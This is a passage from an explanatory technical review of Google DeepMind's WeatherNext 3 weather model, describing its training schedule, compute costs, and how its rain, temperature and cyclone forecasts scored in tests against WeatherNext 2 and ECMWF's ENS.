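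WeatherNext 3's forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and size generally have too little spread, and less than WeatherNext 2's. Rasp and colleagues suggest that the larger network may overfit the cyclone data.

A mask's effects also don't last as long as a separate network's. A network that makes deserts slightly too warm does so in all its members for the full 15 days. A mask with the same fault lasts for only six hours, so the effects of successive masks partly cancel out.

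### Ten training stages

Each training step uses 64 examples to adjust the weights once. WeatherNext 3 takes 591,000 steps in ten stages, which fall into six groups:

| Stages | Training | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Both grids at 1° | 500,000 |
| 3 | Both grids at 0.25° | 32,000 |
| 4 and 5 | Cyclones added, at 0.25° | 25,000 |
| 6 | Fine grid at 0.1° | 8,000 |
| 7 and 9 | Forecasts of two to eight steps | 10,000 |
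| 8 and 10 | Station head only | 16,000 |

Much of this schedule comes from the June 2025 design. It has the same number of steps at 1° and at 0.25°, and the same total of 18,000 later steps on the whole weather forecast, which now include a 0.1° grid. The other 41,000 steps are for cyclones and weather stations. The operational WeatherNext 2 was also trained for cyclones.

About 85% of the training steps are at 1° because they take much less computation there. The two grids have 130,000 points between them at 1°, 2.1 million at 0.25°, and 7.5 million in the final arrangement, with one grid at 0.25° and the other at 0.1°. All 500,000 steps at 1° together process fewer grid points than 9,000 steps at the final resolution. The processor's work falls by less. In WeatherNext 2, it fell by about three-quarters, because the processor used a mesh of 10,242 points at 1° instead of 40,962.

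A 1° grid is fine enough to show how a low-pressure system crosses the Atlantic or how a continent warms during the day. The network can learn these patterns there with little compute and keep them when the grid becomes finer, because it uses the same weights at every grid point. However, a finer grid increases the totals that reach the processor, because the encoder adds up the contributions from all the grid points for each mesh point. There are about 6 grid points per mesh point at 1°, 25 at 0.25° and 158 at 0.1°. The developers therefore divide the totals by 4 at 0.25° and by 25 at 0.1°, which keeps them about the same size as in training at 1°.

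The first 400,000 training steps use 12-hour forecast steps, and the next 100,000 use 6-hour ones. Training includes satellite images and both satellite-based rain estimates from the beginning, although at 1° resolution they can show only large areas of cloud and rain.

In stage 4, the developers add outputs for cyclones. For 5,000 steps, they train only these outputs and keep the rest of the network frozen. The new outputs start with random weights, so their first predictions are almost worthless, and large corrections could damage what the rest of the network has learned. Once the outputs work reasonably well, the developers train the whole network for another 20,000 steps.

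The fine grid reaches 0.1° in stage 6. Starting with this stage, the developers use only HRES data from 2016 onward, so the network has far fewer years of data for learning fine detail than for learning the general behavior of the atmosphere. The 8,000 steps use 512,000 examples, drawn from about 61,000 starting times.

In stages 7 and 9, the network runs on its own output for two steps, then three, and so on up to eight. Eight steps cover two days, the same maximum as in WeatherNext 2. This training takes more computation because each example requires several forecasts in a row. The developers also reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. From three forecast steps onward, it is a hundredth of the rate in stage 6, so this training makes only small refinements to the network.

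### Adding recent years

The station head trains in stages 8 and 10, with the rest of the network frozen. It trains for 12,000 steps in stage 8, before the last stage of training for the whole network, and for another 4,000 steps in stage 10 to adapt to the changed weights.

Splitting the station training this way reduces the computation needed to produce versions with different end dates. The first eight stages use data only up to the end of 2022, and the last two, which take just 5,000 steps, add more recent data. Google can therefore make a new version by repeating only the last two stages. Google trained one version on data up to the end of 2023, so that the developers could test it on the weather of 2024, and the live version on data up to 30 June 2026.

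Recent data were especially important for the live version because ECMWF upgraded its system in May 2026, which changed the analyses that WeatherNext 3 starts from. To get more examples from the upgraded system, Google also used experimental data that ECMWF had produced with it between 20 January and 11 May.

Even so, the network was trained on few of the new analyses. If the developers drew examples evenly from 2016 to June 2026, only about 4% came from the upgraded system, or about 2,700 of the 64,000 examples in stage 9. That was the only stage that could train the whole network on the new analyses, and its learning rate was very low. The live model may therefore still be better adapted to the older analyses.

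### Weighting unequal sources

A cyclone's wind map covers about 60 grid points in the tropics, while an ordinary weather map at 0.25° covers 1.04 million. If the loss simply added up the errors at all points, the cyclone would have almost no influence on training. Rasp and colleagues therefore average the errors within each variable before they combine the variables:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}}_i .$$

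Here $\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}}_i$ is the average score for variable $i$ over the places and times that have data, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight that the developers choose. The average for cyclone wind includes only points near a cyclone, so this variable can influence training as much as a global variable with the same weight. The developers first scale most variables to a similar range so that units do not affect their importance.

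Cyclone position, maximum wind and minimum pressure each have a weight of 20, and measures of cyclone size have a weight of 2. Temperature at a pressure level has a weight of 1, before an adjustment for height. The large cyclone weights help the network learn about rare storms, but they may also cause it to memorize the few thousand storms in the archive.

Among ordinary weather variables, air temperature at 2 meters has a weight of 0.5, 20 times the weight of each wind component at 10 or 100 meters. Training therefore puts more emphasis on improving temperature than surface wind. Each satellite channel has a weight of 0.05, the same as sea-level pressure. For rain and cloud cover, an additional term scores the global average of each forecast.

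Temperature and dewpoint at weather stations each have a weight of 1. These weights don't affect the balance with other data because the station head trains alone. Averaging still matters within the station data because the number of available readings changes from hour to hour.

### Preparing for missing inputs

WeatherNext 3 can use past rain and sunshine totals as input, but it does not have them at the start of a live forecast. At the second step, it has its own predictions for the latest six hours, but no totals for the six hours before that. It has totals for both periods only from the third step onward.

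Past rain is a good guide to rain in the next few hours, so a network that always had it in training would learn to depend on it. The first forecast step in live use, where this input is missing, would then be poor. To prevent this, the developers hide these inputs at random during training, a method called input dropout, and fill the hidden channels with average values from the training data. They hide a data source completely 90% of the time, as at the first step, and partly 2% of the time, as at the second step. In the other 8% of cases, they leave it complete.

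These proportions differ greatly from those in a 15-day forecast, where 58 of the 60 steps have complete inputs. Rasp and colleagues do not explain the choice, but errors in the first step affect the whole forecast, which is a good reason to train on that step most.

The same average values replace satellite images for the years before 2016. About 89% of the starting times in the 1° and 0.25° stages come from those years, so the network first learns about the atmosphere mostly without images. From stage 6 onward, it trains only on years with images. If the live satellite feed failed, Google could try running the model with average values instead, but Rasp and colleagues do not report testing this.

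### Splitting the work across chips

The finer grid increases the memory the network needs. The 0.1° grid alone requires 6.6 billion numbers (1,024 at each of 6.48 million points), compared with 0.8 billion for the 0.25° grid of WeatherNext 2. Training needs even more memory because calculating how to adjust the weights requires intermediate results from both sample forecasts.

Rasp and colleagues therefore divide the mesh by longitude and give each part to a different chip. Sending data between chips takes time, so this arrangement keeps most transfers between the grid and the mesh within one chip. Only part of the transfer from the mesh back to the grid requires all the chips to communicate. Dividing the work this way does not change the forecast, apart from rounding.

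### Training and running costs

Training one network took about 6.7 days. The two networks together used 4.8 chip-years on TPUv4 and 8.9 on TPU7x, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year. In total, this is about 2,500 chip-days per network, compared with 490 for WeatherNext 2. Since WeatherNext 2 needed four networks, total training compute rose by less, from about 1,960 to 5,000 chip-days.

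Chip-days are only a rough measure of the computation used in training because the two models were trained on different chips. Google trained WeatherNext 2 on TPUv5p and TPUv6e. It trained WeatherNext 3 partly on TPUv4, which is older than both, but about two-thirds of the chip time was on TPU7x, which is newer and much faster. The amount of computation therefore probably grew by more than the number of chip-days did.

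The compute needed to run each model is easier to compare, since both papers give times for TPUv5p chips. WeatherNext 3 makes one 15-day ensemble member in about 6.3 minutes on four chips, or 25 chip-minutes. WeatherNext 2 takes just under a minute on one chip. WeatherNext 3 needs more than 25 times as much chip time per member as WeatherNext 2, and about three times as much as GenCast, the slower model that WeatherNext 2 replaced.

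WeatherNext 3 produces about 12 times as many published values per six-hour step as the main network of WeatherNext 2, so the chip time per value has roughly doubled. This comparison is somewhat unfair to WeatherNext 3. It leaves out the satellite images that the model also predicts but Google does not publish, which add about 430 million values per step on the fine grid. The time for WeatherNext 2 also excludes its second network, which supplied the hourly values.

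All members can run at the same time, so 256 chips could produce a 64-member ensemble in 6.3 minutes. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, a 48-hour run would take about 50 seconds on the same chips. With four long runs and 20 short ones a day, WeatherNext 3 would need about 180 chip-hours daily, the equivalent of seven or eight chips running continuously. Four daily runs of WeatherNext 2's main network need about 4 chip-hours.

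## Tests on the weather of 2024

Rasp and colleagues compared the forecasts of WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3 on the weather of 2024. They used versions of both models trained on data up to the end of 2023, which excluded the test year. They made decisions during development using another version of WeatherNext 3, trained only on data up to the end of 2022. This reduces the risk that they tuned the design to the weather of 2024.

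Most of the scores cover forecasts initialized at 00 and 12 UTC, which gives 732 starting times in 2024, a leap year. Successive forecasts cover much of the same weather, so they provide less evidence than 732 unrelated cases would. But the full year includes every season in both hemispheres.

At the same lead time, WeatherNext 3 has newer data than WeatherNext 2. For a forecast initialized at 00 UTC, WeatherNext 3 also receives the satellite images from 00 to 05 UTC, while WeatherNext 2 receives nothing newer than the 00 UTC analysis. The comparison is fair from a user's point of view, because the images are available by the time a live run starts. However, some of the gain at short lead times may come from the newer data rather than a better network.

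Google developed both models and ran the tests, so its researchers chose the metrics, the rain thresholds and the competing forecasts. Their rule was to compare WeatherNext 3 with the best existing global model for each task. For most variables this was WeatherNext 2, and they used ENS mainly for variables that WeatherNext 2 does not predict.

### Agreement with ECMWF's analysis

Both models start from the HRES analysis and learned to predict it, so they can be scored against it on equal terms. But this scoring treats errors in the analysis as correct, so a model that reproduces them scores better. ECMWF usually checks its own forecasts against a slightly different version of the analysis, with an extra processing step that mainly affects surface temperature.

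On pressure levels, where both models have a 0.25° grid, WeatherNext 3's CRPS is roughly 5% lower in the medium range. Rasp and colleagues equate this to about six hours of extra lead time. Errors grow with lead time, so a reduction in error can be converted into hours. Suppose WeatherNext 2's error in a wind forecast is 0.95 meters per second after four and three-quarter days and 1 meter per second after five days. If WeatherNext 3's error is 5% lower at five days, its five-day forecast is as accurate as a WeatherNext 2 forecast for the same time that starts six hours later.

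Rasp and colleagues compare this six-hour gain with the traditional pace of progress in weather forecasting, about one day of lead time per decade. At that pace, six hours would take two and a half years, but WeatherNext 3 appeared only 15 months after the design of WeatherNext 2. The improvement is similar in size to the previous one, when WeatherNext 2's design beat GenCast by 6.5% on the weather of 2023, though the step to WeatherNext 3 required far more computation.

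WeatherNext 3 has a larger lead over the physics-based forecasts of ENS than over WeatherNext 2. In the test on 2023, the cyclone version of WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 10.8% lower than ENS's. If that gap was similar in 2024, a further 5% reduction would put WeatherNext 3 about 15% below ENS.

Humidity in the middle and upper atmosphere improved most. Rasp and colleagues take this as a hint that the satellite images help, which is plausible because two of the 11 channels respond strongly to water vapor at those heights. But ECMWF also uses water-vapor channels from geostationary satellites in its analysis, at least where the sky is clear. At short lead times, the forecast may therefore agree with the analysis it is scored against partly because both use the same measurements.

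For some variables, WeatherNext 3 was no better than WeatherNext 2, or was worse, at a lead time of six hours and occasionally at 12. This is surprising because the satellite images are newest relative to the forecast at six hours. Rasp and colleagues have no firm explanation and call for further experiments. The images, including their cloudy areas, may move the forecast away from the analysis used to score it, which makes little use of clouds. The forecast could then be closer to the real atmosphere and still get a worse score.

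They add that the six-hour scores hardly matter in practice because of the seven-hour latency. That argument does not apply to the 12-hour exceptions, because a 12-hour forecast reaches users five hours before the time it describes, when many still need it.

### Surface variables on the finer grid

For surface variables, Rasp and colleagues compared the forecasts with the HRES analysis at 0.1°, after interpolating WeatherNext 2's coarser forecasts to the same points. WeatherNext 3 was more accurate for all the surface variables that both models predict, with the largest gain in air temperature at 2 meters. Some of this gain comes from resolution alone, but WeatherNext 3 was also more accurate, by a smaller margin, at points that both grids share.

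WeatherNext 3 had a substantially lower CRPS than ENS for dewpoint, cloud cover and sunlight. A version of WeatherNext 2 with these variables would have been harder to beat than ENS. The dewpoint scores of ENS were also slightly worse because Rasp and colleagues downloaded some of its forecasts from TIGGE, an archive that stores them with less precision. For temperature, the most affected variable, they estimate that this raised the CRPS of ENS by about 0.02 degrees, much less than the gap between ENS and WeatherNext 3.

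The HRES data are weakest as a reference for clouds and sunlight. Their sunlight totals come from short physics-based forecasts, so a good score shows that WeatherNext 3 can predict what ECMWF's model will calculate. The trial did not include ground measurements of sunlight, which a solar farm would need to judge the forecasts.

A similar problem affects the hourly forecasts, which Rasp and colleagues checked for lead times of up to two days. Between analyses, the reference is a short HRES forecast, as in training. The measured errors jump every six hours because the reference changes. At 05 UTC, it is a five-hour forecast from the 00 UTC analysis, which is also the starting point of the forecast being tested. At 06 UTC, it is a new analysis with new observations. The true errors probably grow more evenly.

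### Temperature, humidity and wind at airports

Thermometer readings provide a more independent check. The main station test uses readings from the roughly 250 airport stations that the developers kept out of training.

The station head's temperature forecasts had a CRPS up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. Both of these largest reductions were at short lead times. If they were at the same lead time, WeatherNext 2's CRPS there was about 14% lower than ENS's. The station head's gain over ENS in relative humidity was similar to its gain in temperature.

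These gains are several times larger than the 5% on pressure levels because much of the error in a one-day temperature forecast is local. A model may predict the right air mass but place an airport in the wrong part of a valley. The station head can correct such errors but can do little about a front that arrives a day late. Suppose the total error is 1 degree on the first day and 2 degrees on the tenth. Removing 0.3 degrees from each reduces the error by 30% on the first day but only 15% on the tenth.

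Rasp and colleagues applied the standard elevation correction to the competing temperature forecasts, which improved the coarsest forecasts most. They also interpolated between grid points, after finding that using the value at the nearest grid point gave worse results.

Forecasts of wind speed at 10 meters improved by about 5% at early lead times. The developers had not used wind readings in training, so this gain must come from the finer grid and the better forecast of the atmosphere. A gust or a nearby building can change the measured wind without affecting the average over a 10-kilometer grid cell, and no global model can predict these local effects. Even a perfect forecast for the cell would have a sizable error against the instrument, which limits the possible percentage gain.

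Rasp and colleagues also checked whether the station head had memorized its training stations, and they conclude that it does overfit, but only by a few percent. Its temperature error was almost the same at training stations and withheld ones, and its humidity error was slightly lower at training stations. WeatherNext 2 and ENS, neither of which was trained on station data, had slightly larger errors at the training stations, so those stations happened to be harder to forecast. Without overfitting, the station head should have had larger errors there too.

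### How far the station results extend

Google DeepMind promises more accurate forecasts "even in locations the model hasn't encountered in training". The airport test supports this for places near other stations. When developers withhold 5% of stations at random, the station nearest to any withheld one has a 95% chance of remaining in the training data. So even if an airport near Lyon is withheld, the network has probably learned from nearby stations with a similar climate and terrain.

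The withheld stations also have the same geographical gaps as the whole collection. If 10 of the 250 withheld airports were in a region where forecasts were 20% less accurate than elsewhere, the average would worsen by less than 1%. Poor forecasts in the Andes or central Africa could therefore barely change the average.

A stricter test would train the station head without any stations from a particular country or mountain range, then score it on the stations left out. Rasp and colleagues report no such test. The head may still do well in regions with few stations, since much of what it learns about cold valleys and windy ridges should apply on any continent, but the trial provides little evidence about those regions.

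### Rain against satellites, radar and gauges

Google notes in its list of limitations that researchers often leave ERA5 rain out of their headline results because of its known faults. Rasp and colleagues instead checked rain forecasts against three other records. For the forecast trained on PARDIG, the table gives the largest reductions in CRPS relative to WeatherNext 2 and ENS, all at early lead times.

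| Record | Area | Rain total | Direct training target | Largest reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG Final | Global | 6 hours | Yes | 60% |
| MRMS | Contiguous United States | 6 hours | No | 30% |
| Rain gauges | Many countries, unevenly | 24 hours | No | 10% |

The comparison with IMERG favors WeatherNext 3 the most, partly because the model was trained on IMERG. The forecast being tested comes from a different output head than the one trained on IMERG, but the heads share the rest of the network, which that training also shaped. PARDIG and IMERG also both depend on the GPM satellites and geostationary images, so they may share some errors. WeatherNext 2 was trained on rain from ERA5, and ENS calculates rain with ECMWF's physics-based model, so neither was adapted to IMERG.

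Light rain makes the difference larger. ERA5 has rain over much more of the globe than IMERG, so a model that imitates ERA5 will often forecast drizzle where IMERG is dry. If all ten members of an ensemble predict 0.3 millimeters of rain and IMERG has none, the CRPS is 0.3 millimeters. If only two members predict 0.3 millimeters and the other eight predict none, the CRPS falls by 96%, to 0.012 millimeters. Over oceans and deserts, a model can lower its CRPS a lot just by forecasting less drizzle.

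However, some of that drizzle may be real. Where IMERG misses light rain, WeatherNext 3 scores better by missing it too.

*MSWEP V3* (2026), which introduces a new edition of the rain record MSWEP, scores the daily totals of rain records against 15,958 gauges, using the Kling-Gupta efficiency. This measure combines correlation, average amount and variability, and a perfect score is 1. The median score was 0.61 for ERA5 and 0.46 for IMERG Late, which lacks the monthly gauge adjustment of the Final version that Google used. In the PARDIG tests by Shalev and colleagues, IMERG Final scored better than ERA5 for hourly rain at gauges. Which record is more accurate therefore depends on the version of IMERG and on how researchers compare the totals, and a forecast that moves closer to IMERG does not always move closer to the rain that fell.

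MRMS is a stronger test because it relies mainly on ground radar and WeatherNext 3 did not learn from it. Rasp and colleagues consider it more accurate than IMERG, and they excluded areas where the radar data were poor. But MRMS covers only the contiguous United States, and ERA5's random errors are largest in the tropics. The older rain forecasts were probably already better in the United States than in the tropics, which left WeatherNext 3 less room to improve on them. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence about rain forecasts in tropical countries such as Nigeria or Indonesia.

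The gain was smallest against rain gauges, partly because that test used daily totals instead of six-hour totals. Suppose a shower falls at 17 UTC but the forecast puts it at 19 UTC. In six-hour totals this counts as two errors, a missed shower before 18 UTC and a false one after it. In a daily total, the forecast is correct. Daily totals therefore hide improvements in timing, and timing is one of the known weaknesses of ERA5's rain.

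A gauge also measures rain at one point, while a forecast gives an average over a grid cell of up to 100 square kilometers. A shower can soak one side of the cell and miss a gauge on the other. Suppose this mismatch accounts for 0.7 millimeters of an average error of 1 millimeter. The remaining 0.3 millimeters is the part that a better model can reduce, and a model that removes a third of it improves the score by only 10%.

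The three records overlap somewhat, because IMERG Final and the version of MRMS in the trial both include corrections based on gauges. But their main sources of data differ, and WeatherNext 3 did better than WeatherNext 2 against all three, so the gain is unlikely to come only from imitating IMERG. The 30% improvement against US radar is the best single measure of the gain in six-hour rain, although it is a maximum and applies to one country.

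### Light rain, heavy rain and river basins

Rasp and colleagues also scored forecasts of the probability that six-hour rainfall would exceed 0.2, 1 or 4 millimeters. WeatherNext 3 had a better Brier score than WeatherNext 2 and ENS at all three thresholds and all lead times. The gains were largest for the lowest amounts, around the boundary between rain and no rain.

This evaluation is less informative about floods. Four millimeters in six hours averages less than 0.7 millimeters an hour, which is light rain if it falls steadily. At that threshold, a storm that drops 100 millimeters counts the same as one that drops 5. CRPS accounts for the amount, but a yearly average includes far more ordinary wet and dry days than disasters.

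Rasp and colleagues stopped their rain tests at 4 millimeters because correct forecasts of heavier rain are too few for a reliable score, and they leave extreme rain to later work. In its announcement, Google nevertheless presents the new rain training as a solution for AI forecasts that blur rain or miss the edges of severe storms. The training data, PARDIG, places heavy rain much better than ERA5 does, but the 2024 scores do not show whether WeatherNext 3 can forecast such rain a day or two ahead.

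WeatherNext 3 also gave more reliable probabilities of rain. Its probabilities of more than 1 millimeter in six hours were closer to how often IMERG showed that much rain than those of WeatherNext 2 and ENS, and the match stayed stable through all 15 days. Rasp and colleagues describe the older models as overconfident. ENS was especially poor six hours into the forecast, probably because rain in a physics-based model takes some time to settle after the model starts.

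A model that gives a 70% chance of rain on days when IMERG has rain only half the time may be overconfident because its members are too alike, or it may produce rain too often. Models that follow ERA5 or ECMWF's physics have a known tendency to produce too much light rain, which would also make their forecast probabilities too high. WeatherNext 3 had the further advantage of being trained on IMERG, which supplied the observed frequencies. The same comparison with radar or rain gauges would be more convincing.

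For flood forecasting, the total rain over a river basin can matter more than the rain at any one point. Rasp and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 with ENS on the average and maximum rain within areas of different sizes, again using IMERG. They found no systematic loss of skill as the areas grew, which suggests that the members combine wet and dry places fairly realistically.

### The promise of "up to 50%"

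In its announcement, Google says users of its products will see "up to 50% more accurate precipitation forecasts" when they plan a day or more ahead. According to its developer pages, this figure refers to a reduction of up to 50% in Brier score and CRPS compared with physics-based models, with forecasts scored against IMERG.

The promise is therefore based on the record that shows the largest improvement for WeatherNext 3. The largest reduction in CRPS was 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. Google does not explain why it uses 50% for users and 60% elsewhere. The 60% probably applies to lead times shorter than the one day mentioned in the promise, with the advantage shrinking at longer lead times.

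The comparison with a physics-based forecast also doesn't measure the improvement for the many users who rely on Search or Gemini, because both already used WeatherNext 2 before September 2026. The announcement gives no figure for how much the forecasts in those products improved.

"More accurate" is also easy to misread. A 50% reduction in the Brier score could mean a fall from 0.10 to 0.05, but it does not mean that the forecast is right 50% more often. An app that correctly predicted whether it would rain on 85 days out of 100 could not be right on 50% more days, because that would be more than 100.

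Google also says that the greatest improvements will come in regions where forecasts have been less reliable. This is plausible for the tropics, where ERA5's rainfall data is weak. But Rasp and colleagues don't report separate rain scores for Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The only rainfall record they use that covers nearly all of those regions is IMERG, and WeatherNext 3 was trained on it.

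Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (2026) repeats the 50% figure without stating what it was measured against, and says the improvements could be especially important in parts of Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Google's announcement lists those regions in connection with the 5-kilometer forecasts of temperature and humidity.

### Tropical cyclones

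Rasp and colleagues compared both models' cyclone forecasts with the IBTrACS archive, using storms from every ocean basin in 2024 and four runs a day. Like the US hurricane center, they used each model's previous run, shifted to match the latest observation of the storm. They counted a case only if both models predicted the storm and the archive listed it as tropical or subtropical at that time.

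WeatherNext 3's average forecasts of a storm's position and maximum wind were slightly but consistently more accurate than WeatherNext 2's. Forecasts of storm size improved more, especially between one and three days ahead. Size here means how far winds of at least 34 knots (63 km/h) extend from the storm's center, averaged over four directions. This distance helps determine when people on the coast must finish preparing, because gale-force winds can arrive many hours before the center.

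The small gains in track and intensity are understandable, since WeatherNext 2 had already been trained on the same archive and set a high standard, especially for tracks. Many of the other changes in WeatherNext 3 also have little to do with cyclones. The network still predicts cyclones on the 0.25° grid, and these predictions don't use the station head, which gave the largest temperature gains.

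Counting only storms that both models predict makes the comparison of errors fair, but it leaves out other mistakes. If one model fails to predict that a storm will form, or ends it three days too early, those cases are excluded for both models. False alarms are also excluded, because the archive contains no matching storm. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which model better predicts whether a storm will exist.

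The ensemble's uncertainty estimates became worse in some respects. Rasp and colleagues divided the spread of the members by the typical error of the ensemble mean, so the ideal ratio is 1. For maximum wind and the extent of 34- and 50-knot winds, WeatherNext 3's ratio was generally too low and lower than WeatherNext 2's. For the extent of 64-knot winds and the storm's position, the ratio was slightly worse than WeatherNext 2's at early lead times and slightly better at later ones.

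A model can thus have a better average forecast and still give worse probabilities. Suppose the ensemble mean for a storm's wind is 100 knots and the real uncertainty follows a bell curve centered on that mean, with a standard deviation of 15 knots. The chance of at least 113 knots, the threshold for a Category 4 hurricane, is then about 19%. If the ensemble members have a standard deviation of only 10 knots, the forecast chance is about 10%. An emergency manager who orders an evacuation at 15% would not order one.

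## Comparisons that isolate one change

The tests on 2024 data compare two finished models that differ in many ways, so a better score does not show which change caused it. Developers usually find out through an ablation, in which they remove one component, train the model again and measure how much worse it gets. Rasp and colleagues report no ablation scores for any of the major changes in WeatherNext 3. But several of their comparisons involve little besides one change, and these partly explain the improvement in rain and temperature forecasts.

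### Starting every hour

To measure the value of hourly runs, Rasp and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 with the same model limited to its 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC runs. They counted lead time from the moment a user consults the forecast, again assuming a seven-hour latency.

Suppose someone checks at 16 UTC whether it will rain at 18 UTC. With hourly runs, the newest forecast is the 09 UTC run, which has to predict nine hours ahead. With six-hourly runs, it is the 06 UTC run, which has to predict 12 hours ahead. The hourly system has a three-hour advantage at 16 UTC, but the advantage depends on the time of day:

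| Time of decision | Newest hourly run | Newest six-hourly run | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 UTC | 06 UTC | 06 UTC | none |
| 14 UTC | 07 UTC | 06 UTC | 1 hour |
| 15 UTC | 08 UTC | 06 UTC | 2 hours |
| 16 UTC | 09 UTC | 06 UTC | 3 hours |
| 17 UTC | 10 UTC | 06 UTC | 4 hours |
| 18 UTC | 11 UTC | 06 UTC | 5 hours |

At 19 UTC the 12 UTC run becomes available in both systems, and the cycle starts again. The advantage averages 2.5 hours over the day, which Rasp and colleagues round to three. The measured gain in skill for hourly rain totals was equivalent to two to three hours of lead time and mattered most early in the forecast. The gain also followed the daily cycle, from zero at 13 UTC to its largest at 18 UTC.

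This is the best evidence in the paper that the satellite images improve the forecast. In the example, the only measurements the 09 UTC run has that the 06 UTC run lacks are the satellite mosaics from 12, 13 and 14 UTC. Each hour of newer images improved the forecast roughly as much as shortening the lead time by an hour, which is about the gain expected from a fresh analysis. If the images held no useful information, the 09 UTC run should be hardly better than the 06 UTC run.

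However, the scores compare forecasts with IMERG, which relies partly on geostationary satellite images. If IMERG wrongly shows rain under a cold cloud, a forecast that follows the cloud may match the mistake. Rasp and colleagues do not report the same comparison against radar or rain gauges, or for temperature, wind or cloud cover.

The main scores for 2024 exclude this gain because they use fixed starting times and count lead time from initialization. Users of the hourly runs therefore benefit more than those scores indicate when forecasting rain for the next day or so.

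### Scoring only shared grid points

Rasp and colleagues had to interpolate WeatherNext 2's surface forecasts from its 0.25° grid to the 0.1° grid, which adds errors. For example, if WeatherNext 2 correctly predicts 10 degrees at one grid point and 6 degrees at the next, interpolation gives 8 degrees halfway between them. If that midpoint is on a mountain where the actual temperature is 3 degrees, the interpolated forecast is 5 degrees too warm.

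The two grids share a point every half degree of latitude and longitude, about 260,000 in all, or one in 25 points on the finer grid. Neither model's forecast needs interpolation at these points. Scoring only these points hardly changed WeatherNext 3's results but improved WeatherNext 2's, especially for air temperature and sea-level pressure at short lead times. At longer lead times, growing errors in the predicted weather outweigh those from interpolation. WeatherNext 3 still scored better than WeatherNext 2 on the shared points, but by a smaller margin.

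Finer grids therefore explain part of the surface gain, and better forecasting explains the rest. That remainder still combines the effects of the satellite images, the larger network and the additional training data. On pressure levels, both models have the same 0.25° grid, so the roughly 5% gain there cannot come from finer output.

### Two temperature forecasts from one network

The developers trained WeatherNext 3's station head with the rest of the network frozen, so the head's forecasts and the model's 0.1° temperatures are computed from the same predicted atmosphere. Any difference between the two comes from the last part of the calculation.

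At airports withheld from training, the station head's forecasts had a substantially lower CRPS than the 0.1° forecasts. Rasp and colleagues applied the standard elevation correction only to the 0.1° forecasts, so a missing correction cannot explain the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from training the station head on thermometer readings, although it also had a finer elevation map.

Some of the advantage may come from the ensemble's spread. All members start from the same analysis, so their 0.1° temperatures are nearly identical in the first hours, even where the analysis differs from the local thermometer reading. The CRPS of the 0.1° forecast starts high, then improves sharply as the members diverge.

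If every member predicts 10 degrees and the thermometer reads 11, the CRPS is 1 degree. If half the members predict 9 degrees and half predict 11, the average forecast is still 10, but the CRPS falls to 0.5. A head trained on thermometer readings can learn how large local errors usually are and spread its members accordingly from the first hour. The paper gives only the CRPS for this comparison, so it is unclear how much the average forecast improved. Someone who sees a single temperature in a weather app benefits only from an improvement in the average forecast.

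Overfitting does not explain the station head's lead over WeatherNext 2. The effect of overfitting is only a few percent, while the lead is up to 30%. Rasp and colleagues also measured that lead at withheld stations, where memorizing the quirks of individual thermometers could not have helped.

### Two rain forecasts from one network

Whether the PARDIG head or the IMERG head is more accurate depends on the record used to score them:

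| Rain record | Score | More accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IMERG, 6-hour totals | CRPS and Brier score | IMERG head |
| US radar, 6-hour totals | CRPS and Brier score | PARDIG head |
| Rain gauges, 6-hour totals | Brier score | PARDIG head |
| Rain gauges, 24-hour totals | CRPS | About equal |

Each head has an advantage when it is scored against the data it was trained on, so the IMERG result is the least informative. The radar and gauge results favor PARDIG, at least over six hours. Over a full day, the two heads score about the same against gauges, perhaps because daily totals hide differences in timing.

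Both heads had better Brier scores than WeatherNext 2 at every threshold and lead time, against all three records, so the improvement does not depend on PARDIG alone. But because the heads share a network, learning from either PARDIG or IMERG may also have improved the other dataset's head.

The published Brier scores do not include WeatherNext 3's third rain forecast, which was trained on ERA5 and HRES and would make a more useful comparison. If it were nearly as accurate against radar as the PARDIG forecast, most of the gain would come from a better forecast of the atmosphere. If it were no better than WeatherNext 2, most of the gain would come from the new rain data.

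A test on another model supports the second explanation, because changing only the rain data improved the forecast. In *Prithvi-Precip*, Pfreundschuh, Kummerow and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks, one on rain from NASA's MERRA-2 reanalysis and one on IMERG. Each did best against the record it was trained on. Against US ground radar, which neither was trained on, the IMERG version was more accurate on every measure and at every lead time up to four days.

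Training on IMERG may also explain part of the improvement in WeatherNext 3's rain probabilities. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) reports that additional training on IMERG improved the calibration of a model named Laxmi's ensemble. The paper also uses IMERG for scoring, so its result has the same weakness as Google's.

### Changes without a test of their own

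None of these comparisons explains the 5% gain on pressure levels. Rasp and colleagues publish no scores for versions of WeatherNext 3 that lack one of the following:

- satellite images, which leaves their effect beyond the first day or two unknown;
- the larger network;
- the ERA5 data from 1959 to 1978;
- epistemic dropout.

The large improvement in humidity forecasts is some evidence that the images help, but it is not proof. Humidity varies over short distances, and a larger network might predict such detail better even without images.

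Pfreundschuh and colleagues also ran the closest outside test of satellite input, giving their rain model a reanalysis alone, satellite measurements alone, or both. Using both gave the best forecasts, but the benefit over the reanalysis alone faded after about 40 hours. With satellite data alone, the forecast was good at six hours but worse than the reanalysis-only forecast by 12. Combining the two helped most in the tropics and subtropics and very little over the United States, where the reanalysis already includes many other observations.

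If WeatherNext 3 behaves the same way, the images account for little of its gain at five or ten days. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) describes a similar loss of satellite information over time in forecasts of cloud images. But Pfreundschuh and colleagues trained their model only on rain up to 36 hours ahead, which may be why the benefit faded soon afterward. The two models' starting data also differ, with opposite effects on how much satellite data can help. The rain model's MERRA-2 reanalysis comes from a simpler assimilation system than ECMWF's, which leaves more for satellite data to add. However, WeatherNext 3 receives images several hours newer than its analysis, while the rain model's satellite data cover roughly the same hours as its reanalysis.

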